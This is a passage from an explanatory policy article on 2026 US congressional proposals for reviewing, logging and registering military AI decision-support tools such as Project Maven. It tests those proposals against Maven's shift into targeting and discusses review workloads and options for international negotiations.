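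The House draft would make the Pentagon sort systems by factors such as human involvement and the consequences of their use. It calls for audit trails and for periodic reviews of approved systems and their uses. The Pentagon would report twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems and uses it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. It would not have to stop any current operation while it wrote the new policies.

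The word "intended" could weaken all of this. When an office buys a program to sort maintenance data, nobody intends it to influence attacks, so the clause wouldn't cover it. If a targeting cell later starts using the program, officials could argue that it was never intended for targeting. The periodic reviews would not necessarily find the new use, because they apply to systems the Pentagon has approved under the policy. A clause that covered how people use a program would be harder to avoid.

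Another section of the House draft, meant to speed up adoption, sets a goal of making new AI systems available on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. It would create a registry of versions, performance, security and compliance, but wouldn't require the registry to record what people use each system for.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own draft on June 10 by 18 votes to nine. According to the Arms Control Association, covered systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would run a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Bloomberg Law's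 *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also forbid using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the Senate text doesn't specify what human judgment would involve. An officer who accepts a recommendation after four seconds might satisfy the text.

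It is also unclear how far the Senate text covers decision support. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) describes it as covering the review process for "autonomous weapons and AI", which sounds broad. Substantial parts of the text come from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, so that bill is a useful guide to what the wording might mean in practice.

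Kelly's bill applies its general duties to any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates, which is broad enough to include the truck function. The duties include keeping records of what operators did, so that others can review an attack afterwards. But the bill describes several of these duties in terms of a "weapon system". It requires certification, and retesting after a significant software update or a change in operational environment, only for autonomous weapons that can select and attack targets without human supervision. If the committee kept this structure, the Pentagon might have to keep records of how a support tool was used, but it would not have to certify or retest the tool.

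A bill in the U.S. Congress by Senator Adam Schiff defines an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by itself. Because of the "or", the definition would include a weapon system that only identifies targets. Maven might still fall outside the definition, since it applies only to weapon systems.

The Senate committee also wants the military to move faster. Its draft directs the Pentagon to prepare to use AI agents "at scale and speed". At the same time, S. 4784, the bill the committee sent to the full Senate, would withhold some funds until the Pentagon reports on and revises its use of the software acquisition pathway.

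None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate majority leader moved to take up the committee's bill on June 24, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. By October 15, the House had passed its version, but the latest Senate version was still the committee's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put AI rules in the act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). It is unclear whether the House-passed bill kept the subcommittee's clause on decision support.

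The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* is already law, but it does less for support tools. Section 1061 covers notifying Congress of waivers of Directive 3000.09 and legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. Tools the directive doesn't cover don't need waivers, so Congress would not hear about them this way. LawAI, a legal research organization, lists a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models among the act's other provisions. That framework might reach support tools, although assessing a model is different from tracking how each office uses it.

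### Would these rules have caught Maven?

Maven's history provides a rough test of the main proposals. A rule passes if it would have required someone to make or record a decision when Maven's role changed, even if the decision had been to approve the change. The table applies this test to four moments, and the results are inferences.

| Proposal | Labels reach troops in Somalia, from 2017 | Army tests targeting, 2020 | Potential targets go to Ukraine, 2022 | Other models replace Claude, 2026 |
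|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review based on function | Arguable | Yes | Yes, unless an earlier approval covered it | Not necessarily |
| New review when the use changes | No, because it was the first use | Yes | Yes | Only if changing the model counts |
| Register of uses | Would list it | Would list a new purpose | Would list a new recipient | Only if it names the model |
| Log of how often people overrule the tool | Might reveal poor accuracy | Not by itself | Not by itself | Might show a change in behavior |

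Reviewing tools by function would probably have made the largest difference. Maven's software was not a weapon when it drew boxes on video, and under the American definition it arguably isn't one now that it ranks aircraft for a strike. A rule covering any software whose output regularly informs attacks would have applied to Maven by 2020 at the latest. Reviewers could also have set conditions, such as requiring the software to show the age of the intelligence behind every proposed target. That might have helped in Minab, where the entry for the school was years out of date, but only if reviewers had thought to require it beforehand.

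Requiring a new review when the use changes works well for tools first used in an office, because lawyers can leave a maintenance program alone until someone wants to use it for targeting. But the change is hard to detect. The Pentagon's software office can see that a unit has installed a new version, while perhaps only the targeting cell knows that it has started using a list from the supply office.

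A register of uses could supply that information. Each entry would name the unit, the tool, its purpose and the person who approved it. Maven had spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, so with one entry per site, an auditor could have read the register in an afternoon. Two years later, the auditor would have noticed an entry for targeting. A register can't prevent a bad use, and it would be nearly useless if every unit listed the purpose as "data integration".

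Logs of how often people overrule a tool are easy to collect, but they don't show how many of the tool's mistakes people catch. Suppose Anna and Ben each review 100 recommendations and reject five. Anna's tool was wrong five times, and she caught every mistake. Ben's tool was wrong 25 times, and he caught only five. Their logs look the same, although Ben approved 20 bad recommendations. Telling them apart requires finding out which recommendations were wrong, either by checking a random sample later or by adding known mistakes during training. The useful figure is the share of mistakes caught, which is 100 percent for Anna and 20 percent for Ben.

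An incident repository would help most with errors that people catch in time. Kelly's bill would model it on aviation safety reporting and include cases where AI selected a wrong target but nobody attacked it. An error like the mistranslated Arabic word for "payment" would belong there if an American unit made it. The repository could easily exclude the warning about Minab, because the analyst who recorded the change to the building in 2019 was correcting old intelligence, not reporting an AI failure.

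The rules would have less effect on logistics. Review based on function could cover a munitions forecast once planners used it to limit attacks, and the House draft's reference to "operational planning" might be broad enough to include it. But an official who reads "predicts bomb stocks for the next 90 days" in a register may not realize that the forecast determines how many targets a commander sees.

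### The cost of more reviews

All of these proposals take time from people who are already busy. Retired Lt. Gen. Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that using AI in mission and target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". He also warned that controls could constrain AI unnecessarily, and thought they would be hard to loosen quickly enough as the tools improved.

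Delay can harm civilians too, because units may keep using a faulty model while its corrected version waits for approval. To avoid this, the House draft calls for procedures to field systems rapidly after material changes. Whether that protects civilians depends on what the Pentagon checks during the shorter review.

The workload depends mainly on how many tools need a full review. If one in every 100 of Maven's 100,000 users built a new function each year, there would be 1,000 functions to consider. At two working days each, full reviews would take 2,000 days, or about a year's work for nine lawyers. If someone instead spent 15 minutes screening each function and sent only a tenth of them for full review, the screening would take about 31 working days and the full reviews 200, or roughly a year's work for one lawyer. These figures are invented, but they suggest that screening could make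 the burden manageable.

Screening would also need few formalities. Buchan explains that even Article 36 doesn't require a standing committee, and that a single official with enough legal expertise can conduct a review with help from technical experts. But the screener might see only a short description written by someone who wants the function approved. A strict rule gives the writer a reason to call a major change minor, so the Pentagon would also need to check some of the cases the screener decides don't need review.

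Even if the Pentagon kept more records, the public might not learn more. Kelly's bill would protect the repository under classification rules and give Congress classified briefings on its findings. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a full list of targeting tools and their known faults would be very useful to an enemy. The Pentagon could still publish totals, such as how many support tools it had reviewed and how many it had restricted, without identifying any of them.

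### International talks

National rules don't bind other countries' armies, and a government may hesitate to slow its forces down if it thinks its rivals have no such rules. International talks could address this, but when Blanchard and Bruun published their comparison in June 2025, no multilateral forum was dedicated to regulating AI decision support.

The main UN talks concern autonomous weapons, which a group of government experts in Geneva has discussed since 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Since 2023 states have also discussed them in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and at the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. The Geneva group's mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so a tool that leaves the attack to a person doesn't clearly belong on its agenda.

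One of three options Blanchard and Bruun set out is for states to add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, which would let them draw on a decade of expertise about how people work with automated targeting. But states have mostly avoided focusing those talks on any one technology, so they could overlook problems specific to AI. They would also have to limit the talks to the tools most like weapons or spread their attention too thinly. If the talks covered only those tools, they would probably include Maven's strike planning but not its early video labels or its supply data.

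States could instead start a process just for decision support. It could cover a wider range of tools and draw on the rules for AI in fields such as health care and policing. But it would require money and new expertise, and states would have to negotiate its scope at length. It might also produce rules that conflict with those for autonomous weapons. For example, the Patriot air defense system could come under one set of rules in manual mode and another in auto-fire mode.

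The remaining option is to take no specific approach and rely on broader principles for military AI. This is the most flexible, but Blanchard and Bruun expect it to produce few detailed measures. A principle that humans must remain responsible for attacks would have been compatible with every stage of Maven's history, because officials have always said that people make the decisions.

Blanchard and Bruun find all three options defensible and recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process. A dedicated process fits function creep best, since negotiators could begin with how armies use a tool instead of whether it resembles a weapon, but it would still be slow. The Geneva group started a year before Project Maven and was still debating how to regulate autonomous weapons in 2025, by which time Maven had more than 20,000 users. An agreement would also be hard to verify, because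 inspectors can't easily tell whether an officer is using a maintenance program to rank targets.
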